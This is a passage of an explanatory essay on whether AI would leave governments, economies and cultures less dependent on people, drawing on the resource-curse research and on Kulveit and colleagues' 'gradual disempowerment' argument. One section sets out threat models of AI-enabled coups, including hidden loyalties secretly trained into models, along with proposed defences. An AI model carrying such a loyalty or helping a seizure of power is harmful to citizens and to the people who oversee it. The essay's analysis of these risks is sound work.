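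Mathematics shows some signs of overload too. Scientific American reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can check. The mathematician Um Sang-il told a Korean news site, in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), that he sees many more papers by people outside the field who have used AI to settle a small question without understanding the answer. These are experts' impressions, and nobody has published a count. Bulk releases of results add to the work. In October OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts on well-known problems, and the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complains that mathematicians had not asked for them. The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* objected to companies seeking publicity before other mathematicians could evaluate their results.

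In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that more solved problems are simply a gain. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, he writes, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. He sees a computer-verified machine proof as one more tool. Working out a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, he argues, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

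Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that answers aren't useful by themselves, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know and so can't just ask a machine for the right answers. This is a good reason to want people who understand mathematics, but it doesn't show that solving a problem early reduces the number of such people. Mathematicians can still spend the next ten years learning from the proof, and AI may also get better at explaining proofs.

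The more serious worry is that fewer people will want to spend those ten years. Fame has usually gone to the person who solved the problem, and universities hire people who publish new results. If machines find those results first, a young mathematician has less to gain from a decade of hard work, and explaining someone else's proof has never reliably led to a job. Whether the field shrinks then depends partly on whether it changes what it rewards. In the same Proofs and Prompts post, the researcher Levent Doğan criticises the medallists for neglecting the field's system of rewards. He argues that universities spent decades counting papers, so it is strange to blame machines for being good at producing them. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, likewise doubts that mathematicians have looked after their students and ideas as well as the medallists suggest.

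There are no data yet on whether AI has reduced mathematical understanding or the number of people who pursue it. The solved problems are a real gain, while damage to the next generation is a reasonable prediction. People may not even regret the loss if it happens. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) compares it to the loss of browsing library shelves, where people looking for one book used to find a better one beside it. Online search ended that, but he still hasn't been in a library for decades.

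### What institutions gain from AI

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a reply to Hartzog and Silbey, drafted with help from Claude. According to Jotwell, he argues that they compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work, although many people never get that service. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the choice is between imperfect help from AI and no help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got too little or no help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

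AI may already be helping such people. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied complaints made to an American consumer agency about banks and lenders, and found that people who had probably used AI to help write their complaints were more likely to get compensation or some other remedy. These people may have differed from the others in other ways, but in experiments, readers also responded better to complaints that ChatGPT had edited. The invented ombudsman's extra 20 justified complaints a week are therefore realistic. Nobody has measured whether people who write without AI now wait longer or lose more often.

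Consistency is another benefit, because human judgement varies widely. In a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. A single system would treat similar applicants more consistently. But it would also repeat any mistake in every case, as happened in Michigan, whereas an applicant who gets a harsh judge may find a fairer one on appeal.

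Trials in public agencies suggest that AI saves staff a modest amount of time. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. One department ran its own study of the same assistant and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. In a trial at Britain's Home Office, a tool that summarises asylum interviews saved caseworkers about 23 minutes per case. However, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview, and the Home Office removed them from the trial. The models have improved since, so newer trials would probably find fewer errors and larger savings.

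In these British trials, people still made the decisions, and the trials were too short to show whether anyone's judgement got worse. They are good evidence about AI as an assistant but weak evidence about an agency that lets AI decide. Such an agency could keep some staff practised at making decisions themselves, as a hospital could with its doctors, and give them the authority to overrule the system. This would also show where the system and experienced people disagree. But much of the saving that agencies hope for comes from employing fewer people.

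## Whether governments would still need their citizens

An agency that saves money by employing fewer people also depends on fewer people. If a whole state does the same, its citizens may lose some of their hold over it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about states as part of a wider claim that large human systems serve people mainly because they need them. For states, it runs roughly as follows:

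1. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes, their work, their military service and their everyday compliance with the law.
2. Advanced AI, together with robots, could do much of this work, and the companies that own it could pay much of the tax.
3. A government that needs its citizens less also loses less by ignoring them.
4. Governments will therefore have less reason to respond to citizens, even in countries that still hold elections.

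The second premise is a forecast about technology, and the third is fairly easy to accept. Most of the disagreement is about the word "partly" in the first premise, or how much of governments' good treatment of people comes from needing them. If that need explains most of it, losing it would be a disaster, but if it explains only a tenth, courts, habits and elections could probably make up the difference. Nobody has measured the share, so the best available evidence comes from history and from states that depend on oil revenue.

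### What citizens can withhold

In an invented example, a government decides to flood an inhabited valley to make a reservoir, and a third of the country's workers go on strike. Tax receipts fall, trains stop and hospitals cancel operations. Some of the police who are supposed to clear the valley grew up there. After three weeks the government offers to talk.

Now suppose that AI and robots do nearly all the work. The same third of the country objects, but they have no jobs to walk out of. AI companies pay their taxes as usual, and machines clear the valley. The objectors can still sue the government or vote it out, but only if courts and elections keep working when the government no longer needs the objectors' labor or taxes.

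Tax is the first of the three links that Kulveit and colleagues examine. In rich countries, about half of all tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, which gives governments a reason to want educated, healthy people in well-paid jobs. That reason weakens if most revenue comes from AI. Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make the political problem worse, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a reason to protect such payments from politicians rather than avoid them, since people with no income would have even less influence.

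A government that relies on human soldiers and police can't do too much harm to the people it recruits them from, and its forces can refuse orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and local commanders held back the armed men they had assembled. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him and sent other troops, who killed at least hundreds of people. Refusal is therefore an unreliable protection, but replacing soldiers and police with machines that always obey would remove it. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it starts.

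Engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, and such a machine might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But somebody has to decide which orders the machine treats as unlawful, and the government, as the buyer, could influence that decision.

The third link is the law, which officials and judges now interpret with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help draft laws, interpret them and perhaps decide cases, until the rules become too complex for people to use without help. A citizen who relies on the state's AI to learn her rights would find it hard to use them against the state, unless she also has an independent AI adviser.

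Elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, so replacing a politician would change little. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he expects candidates to promise to protect jobs and then find that competition with other countries prevents them from doing so.

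Duvenaud also thinks that unemployment would make citizens more troublesome. He argues that a state can tolerate protests while most people have to be at work in the morning, but could not survive if 30% or 40% of them had all day to block roads, and so would restrict their freedom. Wiblin pointed out that people who are losing their political power would have more time than ever to use it. Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down. They might, but a government facing millions of organised voters with free time could also give them what they want.

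### The intelligence curse

A rentier state is funded mainly by outside income, such as oil revenue, and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Many such states, rich in oil or minerals, end up with slower growth and worse government than their neighbours, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AI will have the same effect on countries that are now rich and free.

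They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. AI directly weakens the first reason. For example, many parents will still want a human teacher for their children, but a government has less reason to pay for one if the pupils will never earn enough to be worth taxing.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work. An oil state also needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, and AI could eventually replace those people too.

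Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approach the shares that oil supplies in those countries, they would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" has begun. This measure is useful because anyone can check it. But Norway treats its people very well, so a high share can't be enough by itself to show that the curse has begun.

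The comparison also fits some countries much better than others. AI companies can threaten to move, whereas oil fields are fixed in place. Most countries have no leading AI company. If their workers lose their jobs to American or Chinese systems, their governments will lose income tax and get very little in return. These governments would still have good reason to care about their citizens' productivity, but hardly any money to improve it. That is a serious problem, but a different one from a government no longer needing its citizens.

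Outcomes vary widely even among rentier states. Drago and Laine cite work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

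Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and used public services to win support. Drago and Laine accept this, but expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts hopeless. Their argument therefore depends at least as much on automated security forces as on tax.

### Does oil really hinder democracy?

The modern statistical debate started with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier level of democracy. By his estimate, a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait, whose fuel exports equalled 46% of its economy, would score about 1.6 points lower than a similar country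 without oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, which slightly strengthens the comparison with AI because it suggests the problem isn't peculiar to oil.

Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each:

- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, hand out favours and prevent independent groups from forming, so people make fewer demands.
- They can spend more on police and soldiers.
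- Growth that comes from oil does not bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise and bargain.

AI could plausibly produce all three effects. The link between tax and representation is the most disputed. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but had not led people to demand democracy.

A correlation across countries can mislead, because countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse.

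In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They argue that this is because governments of developing countries gained control of their oil income only in the 1970s. If so, having a valuable resource matters less than who collects the money. AI profits that stay with shareholders would not create a rentier state, though they could make those shareholders very influential.

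If oil hinders democracy, countries should become more democratic as their oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this in 36 countries whose production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Much of the world was also becoming more democratic during this period, but after 15 years these countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points more than the general trend, and those of the larger producers by about 20 points more.

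Latin America doesn't fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Dunning thinks this is because the rich fear democracy less when the government can pay for public services with oil revenue instead of their taxes.

On balance, oil money has probably helped autocrats stay in power, at least since the 1970s. Ross (2013) summarises the research the same way in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. But the worry about AI is mostly about established democracies, where the record is much more reassuring. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

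Norway is the best-known example of a country that avoided the resource curse. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine take this as evidence that strong institutions can overcome the curse, but add that few countries have them.

Norway is a weaker test than it seems, however, because its government still needs Norwegians to do nearly all the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army. Norway shows that a democracy can cope with a large outside income, which is encouraging, but no democracy has yet had to manage without its citizens' labour.

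### Did governments share power because they had to?

The argument's first premise comes from bargaining accounts of democracy. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and men for their constant wars, and that the people who could supply them demanded something in return, such as a parliament, a court or a vote.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on revolution in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). A ruling elite that faces an angry crowd can promise to share its wealth, but the crowd knows the elite can break the promise once the crowd disperses. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable. The elite will extend the vote if it would lose less from democracy than from repression.

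Suppose, to use invented numbers, that democracy would cost the elite 30% of its wealth in taxes and that putting down a revolt would cost it 50%. The elite would then extend the vote. If automated forces cut the cost of repression to 10%, it would choose repression instead. But AI could also lower the cost of democracy. If the state had so much income from AI that it hardly needed to tax the elite, democracy might cost the elite only 5%, and it would again extend the vote. Dunning makes this argument about oil. The argument fails if the elite owns the AI companies, because taxes on AI income would then fall on the elite.

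Governments' need for their citizens may not be so important. Rulers have needed many people who had no power. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, labour was scarce across the continent. Serfdom faded in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tied their peasants more firmly to the land over the following centuries. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need, which they usually have to do together.

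Ideas and party politics also extended the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, without a war or a threat of revolution. Britain roughly doubled its electorate in 1867 partly because the Conservatives wanted to outmanoeuvre the Liberals, though Acemoglu and Robinson count that reform as a response to unrest. Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment ideas mattered, but think those ideas spread much further because free, educated people also made states richer and stronger.

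In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choices by rulers, including bargains and concessions, could explain at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and made mistakes, such as calling an election they expected to win. This finding weakens the bargaining accounts, but it offers little reassurance to people who live under autocrats, because a ruler with excellent AI advice and surveillance may make fewer mistakes.

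The original reason for a right is also a poor guide to whether it will last. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age to 18, largely because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote because laws and expectations now protected it. However, young Americans still worked and paid taxes, so they had lost only one of several kinds of leverage.

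### Voters who do not work

Pensioners are an awkward case for the argument. They mostly don't work or fight, and they cost the state a great deal, but politicians are notoriously reluctant to upset them. Since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension almost every year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Pensioners vote in large numbers. In the 2020 US election, 76% of people aged 65 to 74 turned out, compared with 51% of those under 25. Workers also have reasons to support pensions, since many have retired parents and most hope to reach old age themselves.

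The usual reply is that pensioners' power depends on workers. A government that cancelled elections to avoid paying pensions would also be taking the vote from workers, who could shut down the country by striking. It is hard to know whether pensioners would still be safe if nobody else worked either.

Kuwait comes closer to that situation. Foreigners do most of the work outside government, while most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state and pay no income tax. Yet for most of the time since 1963, Kuwait had an elected parliament that questioned ministers and obstructed the government's plans. Emirs twice suspended it for several years. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

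Kuwait was never a full democracy, and the foreigners who do most of the work there never had a vote. One small monarchy can't settle the question, but it suggests that people the state hardly needs can keep some political power for a long time, and that a ruler who decides to take it away may not find it very difficult.

### How lost leverage could make a coup easier

None of this requires a plot. A deliberate seizure of power is misuse, and it could happen much faster. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might do it. Anyone who wanted to overthrow a government in the past had to win over soldiers, officials and often a good part of the public. AI that can do these people's jobs removes the need to persuade them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three main dangers:

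- A head of state or other leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Somebody at an AI company secretly trains a hidden loyalty into its models. The army later buys them, and the loyalty may pass to new models that the old ones help to build.
- A few people have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

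Nobody has carried out such a coup, so these scenarios remain hypothetical. The proposed defences are for developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, for outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and for governments to make sure that no single person or office controls the strongest systems.

Amodei similarly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He worries most about autocracies, where the need for humans to carry out repression limits it today. But he warns that AI could also get around the safeguards that stop democracies from using their armies at home, because so few people would have to take part. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such weapons directly.

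If citizens lost their leverage, even slowly and lawfully, all three kinds of coup would become easier. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The German army would not fire on them, and the elected government fled and called a general strike. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and he gave up after about four days. If machines had been running the trains, the power stations and the ministries, Kapp could have ignored the strike.

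Each step towards that situation might be sensible and popular, as it was when the imaginary parliament replaced its police officers with machines and crime fell. Training AI to refuse unlawful orders would not prevent the slow loss, because every order along the way would be lawful. That training could still protect people from the coup at the end.

### Wealth and influence without a coup

People can also gain great political power by getting rich lawfully. Amodei argues that democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population. If AI ends that need and a few people own most of the wealth, they could control policy while everyone else has nothing to bargain with. He worries that this is already starting to happen.

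Amodei draws a comparison with John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune was about 2% of annual US economic output. The same share would have been about $600 billion in January 2026, when Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion. Amodei imagines AI and chip companies earning $3 trillion a year in revenue and being worth $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions. These are guesses, and he runs one of the companies that would benefit. It is also unclear how much political power a given fortune buys, since Rockefeller was the richest man in the country when the Supreme Court broke up his company in 1911.

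Political scientists disagree about how far money already controls policy. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with surveys of what people wanted. Once they allowed for the wishes of the affluent and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference. But J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of these proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. That is a much smaller advantage than many accounts of Gilens and Page suggest, though surveys can't reach the few people with the largest fortunes.

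AI companies and the government also influence each other. Amodei notes that AI data centres account for a substantial share of American economic growth, which gives the government a reason to accommodate AI companies. He adds that technology companies are reluctant to criticise the government, so it isn't obvious which side controls the other.

Whether this counts as an indirect effect depends on the details. Suppose the owner of an AI company donates to both parties, pays for research that favours low taxes and builds data centres in the districts of helpful politicians. She does this on purpose, but breaks no law and means no harm. As with the companion app, the effect counts as indirect if ten rival owners do the same because each would lose too much by being the only one without friends in government, but not if she has no rivals. Her conduct becomes misuse if she pays bribes or uses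 her influence to cancel an election.

Amodei wants AI companies to stay out of party politics, and he proposes higher taxes. Those taxes may be hard to pass, because the people who would pay them gain influence as they get richer, while everyone else may be losing influence. Norway could more easily secure public income from its oil because it declared in 1963, six years before its big oil discovery, that whatever lay under its part of the seabed belonged to the state. AI companies already have private owners, who have the money to oppose a public claim on their wealth.

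## The argument that people keep influence only while they are needed

In the broadest version of the argument about leverage, even the owners of AI companies eventually lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues reach this conclusion by applying the same reasoning to states, economies and cultures. They think humanity as a whole could lose its influence over all three, step by step, as AI replaces people, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

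Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, described something similar in *What failure looks like* (2019). He predicted that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but not at getting what they want, such as fewer crimes. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might end up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Christiano thought many such failures together could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Kulveit and his co-authors add that societies might not correct these failures because they would no longer need the people who suffer from them.

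### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025 as six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
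3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. The systems depend on each other, so one that drifts can pull the others with it.
6. If they drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

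The second claim contains the main idea. Suppose a mining company runs a free clinic in a remote town. The residents can defend the clinic by going on strike or by electing a council that requires it. Kulveit and colleagues would call this explicit alignment, where "alignment" means how far a system does what people want. But perhaps the company opened the clinic only because sick miners can't dig. That is implicit alignment, and it works even if nobody demands anything. Once machines do the digging, the company has no business reason to keep the clinic. The residents also find it harder to defend. They can still vote, but a strike by people the company doesn't employ costs it nothing.

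Kulveit and his co-authors suspect that the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, it is hard to test how much it matters.

The first claim is vague, because societies could serve people "fairly well" and still serve many of them badly. Gilens and Page had already questioned how much average Americans influence policy. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults with very low literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, too early for AI to be a likely cause. If societies were already getting worse at noticing and fixing their problems, AI would be less to blame for later problems, but people would also be less able to respond than the argument assumes.

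### An economy that needs fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues start with the United States economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of output and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. For example, a woman can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody pays her for her own work.

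If AI does the work, most of the money that was paid for it no longer goes to workers. Firms have strong reasons to switch, because AI doesn't get tired, can be copied instead of trained for years like a new employee, and doesn't require them to pay payroll taxes or a minimum wage. A firm that requires a person to approve every decision may lose business to a faster rival, so even employers who would prefer to keep their staff might have to let them go.

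In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do everything. At first, the tasks that still need people limit total output, so employers pay well for them. Later, wages collapse because too many people compete for too few tasks. High wages over the next few years would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it harder to check.

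Companies may stop needing people as customers if they can sell to each other instead. Critch and Russell imagine a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with each other because it is faster. Eventually the companies supply each other with everything they need and have no commercial reason to look after people.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people may be well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

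| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Income that people control | 90 | 200 | 200 |
| People's share of the total | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Price of food, land and energy (today = 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| What people's income buys, at today's prices | 90 | 200 | 67 |

In the relative case, people are more than twice as rich as today, and many of them would be happy with that. Kulveit and his co-authors still count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of the economy's resources towards ends it had chosen.

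### What the labour figures show

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of US output as remarkably stable for over a century, but other measures show a clear fall. The Federal Reserve official Barr said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). It reached its lowest level, 52.8%, in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The Commerce Department's measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026), and 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half.

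*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that workers' share of income in businesses outside farming fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The argument predicts a fall, but most of this one happened too early for today's AI to be the cause. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least nine of the 12.5 percentage points were lost before chatbots existed. American workers have lost about a fifth of their share of income without losing the vote. That is only mildly reassuring, because the argument is about what happens when the share approaches zero.

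*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November estimate by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying more off.

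The 1.5 million is the gap between an actual number and a projected one, not a count of jobs that AI has replaced, and a different starting year would change it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. Growth in the rest of the economy also shows that employers still need people, though perhaps not for the work those people trained to do.

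The evidence that AI is affecting people at the start of their careers is somewhat better. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed across the whole economy. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

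By contrast, in a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring managers, 46% of employers that had at least explored using AI said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they reduced it (Kentucky Chamber, *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring*, 2026). But these percentages count employers, not jobs, so one bank that cuts 5,000 jobs could more than offset a thousand small firms that each add two. Growing firms may also be more likely to try AI.

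AI has probably made it harder for some graduates to find good jobs, but none of this evidence shows that people are losing influence over the economy as a whole. A graduate who settles for a worse job still earns wages, pays taxes and can go on strike.

### If people own the machines

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans would still be in charge of the economy even if wages eventually fell to almost nothing, because income that doesn't go to workers goes to owners, and the owners are human. They could have AI invest for them, as people use fund managers now. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would be so easy to copy that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI wages heavily and give people the money. In the mining town, residents who owned the mine could pay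 for the clinic themselves.

Most people own very little, however. The poorer half of American households hold about 1% of the shares that households own, according to the Federal Reserve. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, so his objection supports the claim that humanity would keep its influence, but not that most people would keep theirs.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that it is hard to keep a share of an economy that is changing so radically. His paper gives the example of English landowners, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit added that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that money can be collected in a person's name without giving that person any say over it. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes, but the king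 can't spend them.

The landowners are a poor example of humanity losing out, since they lost power to other people. For AI to take the place of the entrepreneurs, it would need to own property or make decisions that its owners didn't really control. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to AIs owning property, because a person can let an AI make money unsupervised and still keep the profits. This seems right if the AI is loyal to its owner, but much less so if it isn't.

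### How repairing incomes could weaken democracy

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious way to help people who own nothing, could make the political problem worse. They use it to show how relying on one system to repair another can simply shift the burden. Imagine a nurse who used to pay the state 900 euros a month in tax and now, with no job, receives 2,000 euros a month from it. Her income is safe for the moment, but she now depends on a state that no longer needs her taxes. If she campaigns against the government, it can threaten to stop her payments, and she can't threaten to stop working. The AI companies whose taxes fund her income can demand favourable laws in return, and may use their profits to persuade the public that those laws are a good idea.

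Davidson suggests reducing this dependence by using taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money. The law would require people to invest it and let them spend only the yearly returns. This is better than a monthly payment because no government would have to renew the income, and ending it would mean taking people's property rather than just leaving a payment out of the budget.

Income from a public dividend would still depend on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Most Alaskans had other income, but people who lived entirely on a dividend and could no longer find work would have no way to replace what they lost.

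Another option is to keep people in work. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful. That would preserve some leverage, provided that others needed the work done. If the jobs existed mainly to give people something to do, the state could end them as easily as it could end a payment.

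Links between the economy, culture and the state can also protect people, for example when a newspaper exposes a dangerous product and voters demand a law against it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same links can carry harmful influence, as when tobacco companies spent decades shaping both government policy and public attitudes. They expect the harm to outweigh the protection because the incentive to replace people affects all three systems at once, leaving none strong enough to offset the harm in the others. This is plausible, but they don't show that it is more likely than the protection outweighing the harm.

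### Cultures that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, customs, values and art. They think these compete for followers, somewhat as living things compete for food. Some spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed living people to survive. If a custom did enough damage to a community, the community tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the custom disappeared with it.

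The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, did no harm, but they show how a culture can depend on people to carry it on. They had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and could replace them only by converting adults and adopting children. Only a handful are left. This dependence has always been a loose limit on harmful customs. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, which crippled many women but did not destroy their society. Kulveit and his co-authors agree that the protection was far from perfect, and claim only that it ruled out the most extreme harms.

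AI could remove this limit if it produced, spread and responded to much of a society's culture, because a belief could then thrive even if its human followers did not. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People shared its conversations widely, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could then produce the same personality in other companies' models. Developers now usually train their models not to do this, so people could correct the pattern once they noticed it.

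Societies took many years to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to find new ways of exploiting people faster than people can learn to resist them. Even in a milder scenario, human culture might flourish without having much influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but which remain marginal in the countries around them.

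Davidson thinks the point about human hosts is great, but he expects human customers to provide a new limit. If people have most of the money, they decide which culture sells. People exploited by AI will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well. A movement for human extinction would also struggle to find buyers, because most people very much want to live.

Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he said influence what Elon Musk thinks even though Musk has more than ten million times as much money as the people behind them. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that people who adopt harmful ideas tend to lose influence. Another commenter argued that it might not matter if most AI content were hostile to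 human interests. There may be a limit to how engaging anything can be, so groups with 1% of the budget might produce material about as engaging as everyone else's.

The history of smoking supports both sides of this exchange. Smokers paid for their own cigarettes, so having the money did not protect them from a harmful product. But the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, as people learned about the dangers and governments acted. Davidson expects this kind of correction, but it took more than half a century. Correction would be much harder in a culture where new ways to exploit people appeared every few months.

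### Would leaders and the public let it happen?

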